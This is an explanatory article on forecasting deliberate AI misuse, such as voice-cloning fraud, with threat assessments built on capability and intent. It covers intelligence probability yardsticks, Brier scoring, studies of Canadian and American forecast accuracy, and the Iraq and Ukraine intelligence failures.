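# Forecasting which AI misuse will happen by assessing capability and intent

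## What a threat assessment is

A threat assessment is a judgement about whether somebody is likely to do deliberate harm, and what kind. Intelligence agencies and police forces write them about hostile states, terrorist groups and criminals, and some now cover people who might use artificial intelligence (AI) to cause harm. The analyst asks what the actor can do and what the actor wants to do, then uses the answers to estimate how likely an attack is.

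AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm, and many more kinds of it can be imagined than actually happen. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a UK government paper, lists cyber-attacks, scams, ransomware, currency theft, child sexual abuse images, voice cloning, fake news, market manipulation, terrorist propaganda and help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and says that unanticipated threats will almost certainly emerge too. No defender can prepare for all of these. A company's finance department can have staff call back to confirm a request before they pay anyone, buy software that detects fake audio, or train people to spot forged invoices, but time spent on one of these leaves less for the others. To choose well, the department needs a way to tell which misuse is likely and which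 is only possible.

Suppose a fraudster who already tricks companies by telephone is now considering voice cloning, which uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice from a recording. The fraudster plans to ring an accounts clerk in the voice of the company's director and ask for an urgent payment. A threat assessment would help the company judge whether to worry about this.

### Threat, capability and intent

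Official definitions of a threat require an actor who intends harm. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises British organisations on physical and personnel security, defines a threat in its *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023) as "the intent and capability of a hostile actor" to act against an organisation. The UK government paper on generative AI defines it as a malicious risk involving an actor with intent. A flood in the server room or a chatbot that mistakenly gives a customer bad advice can do a lot of damage, but neither is a threat in this sense.

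Threat is also narrower than risk. NPSA uses "risk" for the likelihood and impact of a hostile act taken together, and recommends that organisations score each from 1 to 5. The fraudster may be just as able and willing to ring a clerk who can release £500 as one who can release £5 million, but the risk to the second clerk's firm is much greater.

A threat consists of capability and intent, but analysts have used both terms loosely. Sherman Kent, a prominent American writer on intelligence analysis during the Cold War, complained that analysts used "capability" to mean a feasible course of action, raw strength or a talent, without saying which. In *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on the history of the concept, Vandepeer (2011) found that assessments often leave both terms undefined. For AI misuse, the ordinary meanings work well enough. Capability is what an actor is able to do with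 the skills, tools, money and people available. Intent is what the actor wants to do and is prepared to attempt.

The fraudster's capability includes voice-cloning software, a usable recording of the director, a plausible script and a bank account to move the stolen money out of reach. Intent means wanting to use voice cloning for the theft, which is more specific than wanting to steal. Someone may be determined to rob the firm but have no interest in voice cloning because forged invoices already work.

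### Singer's formula and its military roots

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer published a paper on the arms race, *Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*, in which he set out the relation as a formula:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Vandepeer calls this formula "quasi-mathematical", which is fair, since neither factor has a unit and he does not suggest that analysts filled in numbers. The multiplication matters because if the factors were added, a powerful actor with no hostile purpose would still count as a considerable threat. When they are multiplied, as the American scholar Richard Betts put it in 1998, "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". Betts pointed out that Britain and France had enough submarine-launched warheads to destroy several dozen American cities, but American warning officers spent no time worrying about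 it. He saw ample reason to fear that Libya or Iran might attempt a nuclear attack if it could, but neither yet could. By the same reasoning, a fraudster who wants to impersonate the director but cannot make a convincing voice clone poses no threat of this kind of fraud, and neither does a sound engineer who has excellent cloning software but no wish to rob anybody.

Singer's formula describes the threat a government perceives from a rival, based on its estimates of the rival's capability and intent. Governments can get either estimate wrong. Singer also saw that the estimates affect each other, since each side's leaders tend to treat the other's weapons as evidence of hostile intent. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI. An analyst might see that voice cloning has become cheap and conclude that criminals are about to start using it, but the price of the software is evidence only of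 capability.

Soldiers had reasoned this way well before Singer. Edwin Schwien's *Combat Intelligence* (1936) weighed capabilities against intentions in a study of the German Second Army at the start of the First World War. When the United States set up the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947, the agency had no doctrine of its own for writing estimates and drew heavily on that of the armed forces, according to Abbot Smith's *Notes on "Capabilities" in National Intelligence*. Smith defined enemy capabilities as courses of action that the enemy was physically able to take and that would, if carried through, affect one's own commander's mission. The intelligence officer listed these capabilities and, according to *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith's article, was also supposed to say how likely the enemy was to adopt each one, wherever the evidence allowed. Estimating those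 likelihoods is close to what a forecaster of AI misuse has to do. The fraudster's options might include a phone call in a cloned voice, a forged invoice and a break-in to the director's email, and the firm wants to know which to expect.

By 1950, assessing capability and intent together had become routine in Washington. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a policy paper for President Truman that shaped American strategy in the early Cold War, has one section on Soviet "intentions and capabilities" and another on those of the United States. It warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would have the capability for a surprise atomic attack. That November, the CIA also assessed Soviet capabilities and intentions, with particular attention to the date by which the Soviet Union might be ready for general war.

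British analysts used the same framework. Vandepeer cites work by the historian Matthew Perl, who found that London and Washington agreed about the Soviet Union's capabilities but disagreed about its intentions. The Americans inferred intentions from Communist ideology, while the British gave more weight to Soviet behaviour. Intent is harder to assess because analysts can only infer it from indicators such as speeches or troop movements, whereas they can sometimes count capabilities directly, as they did once satellites could photograph missile launchers. In the fraudster's case, cloning software on a seized laptop would be direct evidence of capability, and a message asking an accomplice for recordings of the director would be an indicator of intent.

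### Opportunity and vulnerability

Singer's formula covers the attacker but not the target. It also assumes that the analyst knows who the attacker is. That was reasonable when the actors were states, which do not hide their existence. It was less reasonable for terrorist groups, and Vandepeer argues that the formula is too simple for them. Several writers tried to fix it by adding terms.

One of these is vulnerability, meaning how open a target is to attack. Richard Pilch, writing on bioterrorism in the United States, expressed threat as vulnerability × capability × intent. After the attacks of September 2001, some analysts went further and started from vulnerability alone. Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, said they did so because terrorists' intentions and capabilities are hard to judge. A government knows where its airports are even though it may not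 know who is plotting to attack them. But Jenkins also observed that an industrial country has virtually unlimited targets, so an analyst who looks only at weak points ends up with another list too long to act on. Pilch added that the vaguer the target, the less a vulnerability assessment reveals. For example, knowing that British companies are vulnerable to voice cloning is of little use to anyone, but a firm that learns a particular clerk can pay out £50,000 on the strength of a phone call can fix the problem.

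The other common addition is opportunity, which means access to a target that is open to the attack at the time. It depends on both the attacker and the target. The fraudster has an opportunity on the afternoon when the director is unreachable on a flight, the clerk is alone in the office, and the firm has no rule about ringing back. If any one of these conditions changes, the opportunity may vanish, even though the fraudster's skill and greed are unchanged. Opportunity is therefore often what a defender can change most easily. It is also hard to forecast from a distance, because the analyst needs detailed knowledge of both attacker and target.

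Official practice varies on whether a threat assessment includes the target's vulnerability. The UK government's *Threat Levels* (2006) explained that officials set the national terrorism threat level, the public rating of how likely an attack is, by considering the available intelligence, terrorist capability, terrorist intentions and timescale. Security managers considered vulnerability afterwards, when they decided how heavily to guard particular sites. MI5's *Terrorism threat levels* page still lists the same four factors.

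These ingredients are nearly the same as the "means, motive and opportunity" of detective stories, but detectives apply them to a crime that has already happened. If someone has robbed a firm, a detective can rule out any suspect who lacked the means. A forecaster has no crime to work back from. At any moment a great many people have the means, a motive and an opportunity to defraud some company, and most of them won't do it. Finding all three in one person is therefore a rather weak basis for predicting a crime, even though it would make that person a good suspect after one.

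### From information to a judgement

A threat assessment begins with a question from someone who has a decision to make. Analysts then gather what they can from secret and open sources, but it is rarely enough. Lord Butler, who reviewed British intelligence on Iraqi weapons in 2004, described intelligence as often "sporadic and patchy" when it first arrives.

In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets the standards for intelligence assessment. PHIA (2025) requires analysts to separate judgements based on information from those based purely on assumption, and to consider what would follow if an assumption were false. They must also test rival hypotheses. Each judgement must include a hypothesis, a probability expressed in words and a timeframe, so that events could contradict it.

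In January 2024, for example, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The agency sorted attackers into three classes and rated each for intent and capability. It described the least skilled class, which includes opportunistic cyber criminals, as "opportunistic" in intent and novice in skill. It then estimated each class's uplift from AI, meaning how much AI would add to what the class could already do. NCSC also stated its main assumption, that there would be no significant breakthrough towards AI that transforms society in the two years covered, so readers who doubted it could tell which judgements to distrust.

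Besides evidence about the particular actor, analysts need a starting point, such as a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 known telephone fraud gangs tried using a cloned voice last year (the figures are invented). The base rate is 2% a year. A forecaster who knew nothing else about a gang would start near 2%, then raise the estimate on learning that the gang had just bought voice-cloning software. Official guidance contains a similar idea, though it doesn't use the term. The UK government included comparison with previous attacks among the inputs to its threat levels, and NPSA tells organisations to ask whether others in their sector have suffered the same kind of attack.

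A forecast also depends on whether it concerns one actor or a whole class, because an act that is very unlikely for any one actor can be nearly certain to happen somewhere in the class. If 500 fraudsters each have a 1% chance of trying a cloned voice this year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

To express likelihood, British analysts use a fixed vocabulary, the probability yardstick. Defence Intelligence, the intelligence arm of the Ministry of Defence, developed the original in the early 2000s, and the whole assessment community now uses an updated form:

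| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Readers can interpret a word for likelihood very differently if it isn't tied to a number. The 2006 threat levels defined "substantial" only as "a strong possibility" of an attack, which one official might take as 30% and another as 70%. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives two reasons for the yardstick: readers understand the judgement as the analyst meant it, and analysts cannot fall back on phrases such as "Y might happen", which sound like forecasts but commit them to nothing. Analysts still use words instead of a bare figure such as "55%" because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative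 data, and a bare figure would look too exact. The yardstick has gaps between its ranges for a similar reason. Defence Intelligence explained in *communicating probability* (2023) that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy.

Some of the terms can still mislead a newcomer. A "realistic possibility" is a little less likely than not, though the phrase sounds ominous. Events judged "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten, so one of them happening does not show that the analyst made a mistake. Measuring an analyst's accuracy requires scoring many such judgements against what happened.

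Readers also need to know how well supported a likelihood is, because two analysts can reach the same probability on very different grounds. The UK government guidance therefore adds a rating of high, moderate or low confidence, which depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. For the fraudster, a finished judgement might read: "It is unlikely that this gang will telephone a British company using a cloned voice before the end of June 2027. Confidence is low, because the judgement relies on one informant and cloning tools are changing quickly." Here "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance. Because confidence is low, next month's assessment could be quite different.

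## How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

Intelligence agencies seldom check their forecasts against what happened. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser pointed out that American agencies did not check systematically, so nobody could tell whether their best-known mistakes were typical. A few researchers have scored forecasts themselves. The best evidence comes from Canada, where one group of analysts forecast very well. The American evidence is harder to interpret, and people often overstate what it shows.

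### Scoring five forecasts

Suppose an analyst is watching five fraud gangs and estimates the chance that each will telephone a company in a cloned voice before the end of June. By July it is clear that only gang A did. (The figures are invented.)

| Gang | Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Happened (1) | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| B | 70% | Did not happen (0) | 0.7 | 0.49 |
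| C | 10% | Did not happen (0) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| D | 10% | Did not happen (0) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| E | 10% | Did not happen (0) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps, here 0.61 ÷ 5 = 0.122. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens. Because of the squaring, large errors cost much more than small ones, and gang B alone accounts for four-fifths of this analyst's total. The squaring also rewards honesty: a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect the best score by saying 70%. (Some researchers add up the squared gaps for the event and for its absence, which doubles every score, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.)

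Whether 0.122 is any good depends on how predictable the events were. One gang in five used a cloned voice, so anybody who had said 20% for all five would have scored 0.16 without being able to tell one gang from another. The analyst did somewhat better than that. To see why, researchers split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the events. It equals *b* × (1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, the share of events that happened. Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is also the score for forecasting the base rate every time.

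Discrimination measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. The analyst gave two gangs a 70% chance of using a cloned voice, and one of them did. The analyst gave three other gangs a 10% chance, and none of them did. Discrimination is calculated as the squared difference between each group's actual rate and the overall rate of 20%, averaged across the five gangs, which gives (2 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.2²) ÷ 5 = 0.06.

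Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of events that happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they rate at 70% should happen. Here, 50% of the events rated at 70% happened and none of those rated at 10% did, so the calibration error is (2 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.1²) ÷ 5 = 0.022. Combining the parts gives 0.16 − 0.06 + 0.022 = 0.122.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being good at discrimination, and vice versa. Someone who says 20% for every gang is perfectly calibrated if 20% is the actual rate, but is no help in deciding which gang to watch. A forecaster who says 60% for every event that happens and 40% for every event that doesn't is poorly calibrated, but extremely useful once people learn to read 60% as "yes". Adjusting the numbers afterwards can correct poor calibration, but it can't add discrimination that the forecasts lack.

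Another common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guesswork gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Gang A's forecast was higher than those for C, D and E and equal to B's, so the area is 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875.

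Five forecasts are far too few to judge any forecaster. If a forecaster gave two events a 70% chance each, the share that happened could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so even an ideal forecaster would look miscalibrated.

### The Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts. Fifteen analysts wrote them between March 2005 and December 2011 for the Middle East and Africa Division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Unusually, the division gave each forecast a numerical probability in the internal version of a report, using nine values from 0/10 to 10/10, and removed the number from the finished version. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the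 division judged whether the events had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.940. Their Brier score was 0.074, which splits up like this:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240, and the analysts' error score was more than two-thirds lower. Almost all of the improvement came from discrimination, the ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that would not, which reached 76% of its maximum.

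Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not (0.951 against 0.909 on the ROC measure), and analysts did this better on easier questions than on harder ones (0.966 against 0.913). They did it about equally well for forecasts of more and less than six months, and for more and less important subjects.

The analysts' small calibration error came mainly from underconfidence. They were good at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not, but events they thought likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this reflects a professional habit of caution, since analysts must defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers,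 and a confident mistake on an important subject can have serious consequences. Even so, the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%.

Recalibration means adjusting forecasts to correct a consistent bias. Mandel and Barnes pushed each probability *f* away from 50% with this formula:

adjusted forecast = *f*ᵃ ÷ (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

When *a* is 1, the forecast stays the same. The two researchers tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 worked best, which turns a forecast of 75% into about 92%. The average distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7% to 4.2%. Since analysts are unlikely to want to use a formula, the researchers also tried moving each forecast to the nearest point on the division's own scale, so that 60% became 75%, 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. This worked almost as well, with an average distance of 4.6%.

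Removing nearly all of the calibration error would improve the Brier score only from 0.074 to about 0.060, because that error made up just 0.016 of the score. The researchers also chose the value of 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they tested it, and they warned other agencies not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own record. The simplified version is also dangerous for threats because it turns 10% into zero. An agency that treated every 1 in 10 chance of an attack as impossible would eventually dismiss an attack that then happened.

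The 1,514 forecasts were also only about two-thirds of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts that Mandel and Barnes began with. About 16% of the original set had no number because the analyst used a word such as "could" or "might", which was too vague to translate into a probability. Of the rest, about 20% had unclear outcomes, usually because the forecast was imprecise and the evidence conflicted. To check whether excluding these forecasts had made the analysts look more accurate, the researchers scored them too. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when they gave unclear outcomes a value between 0 and 1, and it was 0.097 when they treated forecasts without numbers as 50%.

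Both scores are still good, but the first test is rather lenient. If the outcome counts as 0.5, even a completely certain forecaster can lose no more than 0.25. The second test doesn't show that the vague forecasts were useful either, since a policy maker who reads that something "might" happen learns very little.

### Whether the questions were easy

These results surprised people because of earlier work by the American psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored political experts' forecasts and found them more accurate than undergraduates' but less accurate than those of the better statistical models. His best forecasters' predictions explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadians. The experts were also overconfident, while the Canadians were underconfident.

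In their reply to the Canadian paper, *Judging political judgment* (2014), Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers welcomed it but doubted that the two groups were comparable. The experts in the 2005 book did worst on long-range forecasts, often of five years or more, and they answered anonymously. The Canadian analysts were accountable for their forecasts, 59% of which were for less than six months ahead and 96% for less than a year.

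Tetlock and Mellers also suspected that the Canadian questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, meaning they were within ten percentage points of the truth. Experts had rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but only after the events, when hindsight can make a result look obvious. Tetlock and Mellers compared the problem to weather forecasting, which is much easier in Phoenix than in St Louis. Mandel and Barnes doubted that easy questions could explain the underconfidence, because it was greater on the harder ones.

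Three years after their earlier study, Mandel and Barnes tested whether easy questions explained the analysts' accuracy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) examined a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The analysts were again very accurate and again underconfident. If easy questions had produced the result, accuracy should have fallen on the key judgements, the main conclusions of a report, but it did not. The near-certain forecasts, at or below 5% or at or above 95%, were also no better than the rest at separating events that happened from those that did not.

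This makes it unlikely that the analysts did well by forecasting the obvious, although it can't show how they would have done on somebody else's questions. The researchers could convert only 2,013 of the forecasts into probabilities. The other 1,609, or 44%, used language that was too imprecise. Even when the researchers set all of these to 50%, the full set was much more accurate than various kinds of guesswork.

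### What readers make of words

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research and added new analysis. Forecasts written in words were accurate when researchers translated them into numbers using a fixed scheme, but substantially less accurate when readers relied on their own idea of what the words meant. Mandel and Irwin recommend that agencies use numbers in their forecasts.

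In 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a planned invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to introduce a test on 888,328 forecasts of world events. When they rounded the forecasters' percentages into broader categories, including the seven that American intelligence guidelines use, accuracy consistently fell. The difference between, say, 60% and 70% had therefore carried information. This gives British analysts a reason to keep a private record of the percentage behind each phrase they use from the probability yardstick.

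### American reports against a prediction market

In 2010 the American intelligence agencies set up a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded shares in events, using points instead of money. For example, a share might pay one point if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 0.6 would imply about a 60% chance of a test.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared a prediction market with intelligence agencies' written reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports and posted them on the market as questions. The reports gave no numerical probabilities, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Each analyst also gave a personal forecast before reading the reports.

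On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome and the reports' were 0.416 away. The market had later news, since the questions went up at least 13 days after the reports came out. But when the readers also allowed for later events, the reports' average distance only fell to 0.394, and the market's lead was smaller where the delay had been longest.

Neither the reports nor the market was well calibrated. Of the 24 events to which the reports seemed to give a chance of around 70%, only eight happened. Of the 15 events to which the market gave a similar chance, four happened. Stastny and Lehner's figures imply that 18 of the 99 events happened, so a forecaster who had said 18% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, which is better than the reports or the market (see the next table). The comparison is rough, and nobody knew the 18% in advance, but an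 agency that tracked how often its past warnings came true would have had some idea of it.

David Mandel, who had led the Canadian research, argued that the study had not really measured the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, went back to the data and calculated these Brier scores:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
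| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Report's view, as readers understood it | 0.252 |
| The same, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers' own forecasts, each made alone, were as accurate as the market's. They were less accurate only when they had to estimate what someone else's report implied. Mandel also found a correlation of 0.52 between those estimates and the readers' own opinions. He concluded that their opinions had influenced the estimates, so the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

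Mandel's criticism goes a little too far. Two forecasts of the same event usually agree somewhat even if neither influences the other, so a correlation of 0.52 does not prove that the readers were biased. A report also contributes to a decision only through what readers take from it, whatever its authors meant. Still, Mandel is right that the study can't show that the market's participants were better forecasters than the reports' authors, because the way the reports were written may account for some of the lost accuracy. On 22 of the 83 questions that two or more people answered, their readings of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points.

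In 37 cases, a reader moved their forecast away from the report's, and in 32 of those the reader's forecast became more accurate. Stastny and Lehner think these readers learned from the report's explanation of what was driving events but rejected its conclusion.

The agencies made little use of the prediction market. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it, but one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited them. The market's funding ran out in 2020. Of the 25 officials and analysts interviewed for the paper, 60% mentioned bureaucratic obstacles, such as experts who feared losing status, and 56% mentioned a lack of interest in probabilities.

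### The claim that amateurs beat the analysts

According to a popular story, ordinary people using only the news forecast world events 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The story comes from a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran from 2010 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and Mellers, won the tournament.

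The project recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them for probabilities on questions such as whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. "Amateurs" describes them only loosely. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events, and found them above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The project trained its forecasters to use base rates, put some of them in teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from those with good records. It called the best of them "superforecasters".

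It also recalibrated the combined forecast. Martin (2026) rebuilt a version of this method in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, using the Canadian researchers' formula with *a* set to 1.5. The rebuilt version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.985 on 303 of the project's questions. That isn't directly comparable with the Canadians' 0.940, because volunteers could update their forecasts until just before a question closed.

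Martin repeats the claim that the project beat professional analysts with classified information. Its earliest public source seems to be David Ignatius's column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters did "about 30 percent better" than the average analyst who could read intercepted messages. He gave no data and apparently relied on an unnamed participant in the project. The following year, Tetlock and Mellers cited his column when they wrote that the tournament's forecasts were "reportedly" more accurate than those of the intelligence agencies.

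Later writers have usually cited an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues. That study cannot have been the basis for Ignatius's column. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, the study used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and fewer than 20% of them had closed when Ignatius wrote.

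Goldstein's team found that the project's best method had a Brier score 34.7% lower than that of the analysts' prediction market, at about 0.15 against 0.23. But the two sides had combined their forecasts in different ways. The project used a weighted and recalibrated average of its volunteers' forecasts, while the analysts traded on a market that may have had too few active participants to work well. In their review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the users technicalities and Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb point out that the project also ran its own prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Much of the 34.7% difference is therefore probably due to the method of combining forecasts.

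The study also didn't isolate the superforecasters, because the winning method drew on a mixed pool of regular forecasters and superforecasters. Good Judgment has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and nobody knows how many of the analysts were answering questions in their own field. The study supports only the claim that a well-designed system for combining many people's forecasts of world events beat a market made up of intelligence analysts. It doesn't show that secret information is worthless or that a bright newspaper reader can replace a specialist.

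### How far these results apply to AI misuse

Nearly all of the questions in these studies were about international politics, and most of the Canadian ones concerned one region. Almost all the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, and the longest in the Good Judgment data covered 549 days. The results are somewhat encouraging for an analyst forecasting AI misuse over the next six months. For a five-year forecast, the closest comparison is Tetlock's experts, who did badly.

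Many kinds of AI misuse are also rarer than the events the Canadian analysts forecast. An uncertainty of 0.240 means that about 40% or about 60% of those events happened. If only 2% of gangs use a cloned voice in a given year, forecasting 2% for every gang would give a Brier score of 0.0196, far better than the Canadians' 0.074, without identifying which gangs are dangerous. A low score on rare events is therefore little evidence of skill unless it beats the score from forecasting the base rate every time.

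The Brier score also penalises a missed attack and a false alarm equally if the forecast probabilities were off by the same amount. Tetlock and Mellers observe that analysts whose only error was missing World War III should not expect public praise. A company's finance department might reasonably prefer an adviser who raises several false alarms about voice cloning to one who has a better average score but fails to predict the fraudulent call that costs £5 million.

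None of the studies described here tested the capability-and-intent formula. Mandel and Barnes recorded each analyst's experience and each question's difficulty, importance and timescale, but not whether the analyst had assessed capability and intent separately. A correct forecast that a country would not start a war may well have depended on both, but that doesn't show that the formula helped. To find out, researchers would have to give the same questions to analysts who used the formula and analysts who didn't, then compare their accuracy.

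None of the studies reported separate results for forecasts about a new technology. Canadian analysts forecasting a possible war could draw on decades of earlier wars and crises, but the first analysts to consider voice-cloning fraud had hardly any past cases. Knowledge of the technology may matter more in such forecasts than it did in the tournament. In their review, technicalities and colleagues suggest, with only 40% confidence, that expertise could bring significant benefits in fields such as machine learning.

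## Where judgements of capability and intent have failed

A good average score can hide a few disastrous mistakes, and it doesn't explain how analysts made them. Official inquiries are the best sources for that, because their members could compare what analysts wrote with the evidence the analysts had at the time. These cases show several ways the method can fail, but they can't show how often it does, because governments set up inquiries after failures.

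### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) set out the American intelligence agencies' joint judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme since 1991. It found no evidence of biological weapons stockpiles and no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons.

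The agencies had very little evidence. They admitted they had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, yet put it at between 100 and 500 tonnes. Nearly everything they believed about mobile biological weapons factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The nuclear judgement relied on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which could be used in centrifuges that enrich uranium. The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions as those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

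President Bush appointed a commission to find out what had gone wrong. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, the analysts began with a reasonable hypothesis that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before, and he had hidden a large nuclear programme until the Gulf War of 1991. In November 1990 the agencies had failed to detect a coordinated programme and concluded that an Iraqi bomb was unlikely before the late 1990s. They learned after the war that Iraq had been much closer. By 2002 they took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things, rather than that there was little to find, as they had in 1990. The commission found that the hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption", and that analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. Daily briefings to the president made matters worse because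 repeated reports from the same source looked like independent confirmation.

In Singer's terms, the analysts used their estimate of intent in place of evidence of capability. The State Department's intelligence bureau kept the two separate in a dissent printed in the same document. The bureau agreed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons but thought the evidence inadequate to show that he had restarted a full programme to build them. It considered the tubes far more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq was buying so many and making so little effort to hide the purchases.

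Political pressure is a rival explanation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggested, without proving, that policymakers had begun to unduly influence the agencies. The commission found no evidence of pressure, but it gave weight to the analysts' own denials, and people who tell their superiors what they want to hear don't always notice or admit it.

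### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Twenty years later the American agencies judged intent correctly but capability badly. On 18 February 2022 President Biden warned that Russia would invade Ukraine within the week, and it did (The Intercept, 2022). But officials also told the White House that Russia would win within days. Current and former officials told The Intercept that October that the CIA had expected, at best, a guerrilla war by the remnants of Ukraine's army, and was already planning how to support one. Kyiv did not fall, and Ukraine was still fighting 1,000 days later, as Breaking Defense reported in *After US underestimated Ukraine, DIA developed 'will to fight' analysis* (2024).

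Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described his part in this misjudgement to senators in March 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Botched assessment of Ukraine’s will to fight mirrors Afghan intel failures* quotes him as saying that the Ukrainians were less ready than he thought they should be, and "therefore I questioned their will to fight". He made the Iraq mistake in reverse, using some evidence about the Ukrainians' preparations to fill a gap in his knowledge of what they were willing to do.

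Independent experts did no better. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that they had overestimated Russia's military capabilities grossly and with remarkable certainty. Analysts could count Russia's troops and tanks, but they found it much harder to account for corruption, falsified reports within the Russian forces, and an invasion plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and had no single commander. These weaknesses came up in a podcast discussion described by CNAS (2022), another Washington institute.

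CSIS argues that the mistake did harm before the war began, because pessimism about Ukraine's chances limited the military aid the country received. According to PBS, the agencies, which had also misjudged Afghanistan in 2021, later began reviewing how they judge a foreign government's will and ability to fight. By late 2024 the DIA had developed a way to analyse this and was applying it to China.

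### New York, Bali and London

Iraq and Russia were at least easy to identify, but Vandepeer examined three attacks by small groups and found that in each case the agencies did not know who was about to attack.

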